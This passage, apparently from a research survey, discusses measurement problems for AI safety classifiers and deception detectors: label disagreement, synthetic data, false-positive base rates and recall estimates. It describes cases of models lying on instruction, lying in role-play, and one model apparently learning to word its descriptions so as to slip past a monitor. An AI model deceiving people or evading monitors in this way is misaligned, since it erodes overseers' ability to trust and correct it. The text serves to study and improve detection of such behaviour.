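Language models also disagree with each other when they replace people as labellers. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons in the BeaverTails dataset, every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

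How much annotators disagree also depends on which examples they label. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, and their kappa was 0.55. Training on their labels instead of the original WildGuard ones still raised the average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, so combining several uncertain judgements helped. By contrast, two reviewers in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) accepted 128 and 127 of 128 labels, but they weren't judging blind, because they were also checking whether each label matched its written explanation. Even if a sample of 128 contains no errors, the overall error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

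Higher estimates of error have problems of their own:

- *Protect* (2025) reports that an AI model disagreed with 20.9% of 48,218 public safety labels. The researchers checked only samples of its changes, so this isn't an error rate.
- Astroware, the company behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), re-examined its own classifier's failures and attributes most of the apparent missed harms to wrong benchmark labels. Like OpenAI's first SWE-bench audit, this one covered only failures, and Astroware benefits from the conclusion.
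- *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a reading of eight apparent false alarms. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the dataset labelled benign. The paper warns that eight cases can't establish a rate.

Some teams combine several AI verdicts to label each example. *Aegis2.0* (2025) labels replies by a majority vote of three models. It chose the models and their instructions partly because the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's, so the vote may repeat WildGuard's mistakes. *DT-Guard* (2026) gives examples with split votes a third label, "borderline", which preserves the uncertainty.

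### What synthetic examples leave out

*HaloGuard 1.0* notes that prompts written by language models tend to be clean and uniform in style, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it would be on real traffic. Astroware tries to reduce this problem by imitating the style of real text. It also pairs each harmful subcategory with harmless prompts that use the same topic and vocabulary, so that the classifier has to learn to recognise intent. These pairs should reduce false alarms on sensitive words, but they are still generated by a model and may not match what users write.

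Training data can also differ in length from the inputs a detector receives in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which a test on more short prompts wouldn't have revealed. Harmful requests in this field also resemble ordinary defensive security work, so Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately on general harmless text, harmless requests that look suspicious, conversations with several turns, and long inputs.

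Real traffic gives the most useful false-positive figures. Anthropic's early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. A later version, with a much larger list of harmless categories and new thresholds, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

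In a month-long trial from December 2025, the newer system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from changes other than the new design, such as the policy or the threshold. Some of the flagged queries may really have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of queries were wrongly flagged.

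### One harmful exchange in 100,000

The base-rate problem from network security applies here too. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 10 million exchanges, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the share of alarms that are real rises to 1.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%. Testers would need more than 300,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm to show a rate that low, so a sample of 5,000 is too small.

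### What a deception label has to show

Labelling a false statement as deceptive requires evidence that the model represented something else as true and that it meant to mislead someone, because the model may simply have been wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors is a lack of examples in which both points are clear.

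Intent to deceive is hard to distinguish from habit. A dog that whines at the door, as if it needed the toilet, may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can vary what the listener seems to know and check whether the model's behaviour changes in a way that fits a plan to mislead.

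It is also hard to establish what a model believes. Researchers often ask a question in a neutral setting, then treat a contradictory answer elsewhere as a lie, but the new setting may have changed the model's belief. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so they think the first instruction changed what the model believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

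A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, whereas observers can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions. A model that only holds conversations also takes no actions outside them that could contradict what it says.

### Instructed lies, role-play and unprompted cases

The easiest way to collect examples of deception is to tell a model to lie, because the instruction supplies the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on other kinds of deception. But the person who asks for a lie knows it is false, so the model may not be trying to deceive anyone.

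Even when labels are correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on cases where the prescribed answer is also the true one, the labels "true" and "prescribed" are identical, and the probe could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that in deceptive cases, where the two labels differ, such probes had AUCs near zero at the model's final layer, meaning they ranked answers almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases, with randomly varied codes for the answers, had an AUC of 1.000. This remedy works when the researcher controls the task and knows the true answer.

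Role-play prompts can produce more varied lies, but it can be unclear whether the model is lying or writing fiction. In one scene from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but an actor speaking false lines isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether MASK's prompts were likely in real use, the larger, newer ones mostly answered that they were not. Being asked may have influenced that answer, so it is only modest evidence of whether the models treated the scene as real while playing it.

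Unprompted cases are closest to what a detector is meant to catch, but they are rare and hard to interpret. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, though Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

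### Proposed remedies

One suggestion is to detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent. Examples are easier to produce, and Smith and colleagues say such a detector could also catch strategic deception. However, it would miss a model that misleads with true but selective statements, and labelling still requires evidence of what the model believes. Researchers would also have to decide whether fiction counts as false.

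Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be better evidence of deception. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is fairly safe. But if researchers label every other example honest, all unstated deception goes into the negative class. A test set labelled the same way can't reveal the problem, because a detector that misses those examples is scored as correct on them.

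Fine-tuning gives researchers more control, because they can train a model on invented documents to give it a known false belief and then study what it says. Smith and colleagues point out that the model sometimes doesn't adopt the belief, so researchers still have to check whether it has, with the same difficulties as before.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a stricter labelling procedure. An AI monitor first considers ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, open fiction and a deception the model considered but abandoned. It then decides whether any deceptive content came from the model, its instructions or someone else. The monitor must name the false belief the response would create, and it is not allowed to infer intent from a wrong answer alone. This should remove many false positives, but it can't uncover a belief of the model's that left no trace in the text.

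Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can confirm this without clear examples of strategic deception. They are more hopeful about agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

### Estimating recall from very few natural cases

Suppose testers want to measure recall on the 10 million exchanges above. They read every exchange that raised an alarm and find 90 harmful ones, then read 10,000 random exchanges that raised no alarm and find none. By the rule of thumb used in earlier audits, the detector could still have missed about 3,000 harmful exchanges, so recall could be as low as 3%. To estimate a recall of 90% to within five points from a random sample of traffic, the testers would need about 140 harmful exchanges, and they would have to read about 14 million exchanges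 to find them.

Developers therefore test on harmful exchanges they have deliberately produced. Cunningham and colleagues use about 7,000 attempts by people to extract dangerous information. An AI system grades the replies against a list of expected details. In the earlier programme that Sharma and colleagues describe, some participants scored well on such lists with long, rambling answers, so some replies labelled harmful were probably of little use to an attacker. Recall on deliberate attempts is worth measuring, but it may differ from recall on ordinary users' harmful requests.

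There may be almost no natural positives for deception. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. If a detector catches all five of a developer's confirmed cases, its true recall could still be as low as 55%. Those five are also probably easier to detect than the rest, because somebody noticed them. Developers should report recall separately for instructed lies, role-play and unprompted cases, along with the number of each, even if there are no unprompted cases.
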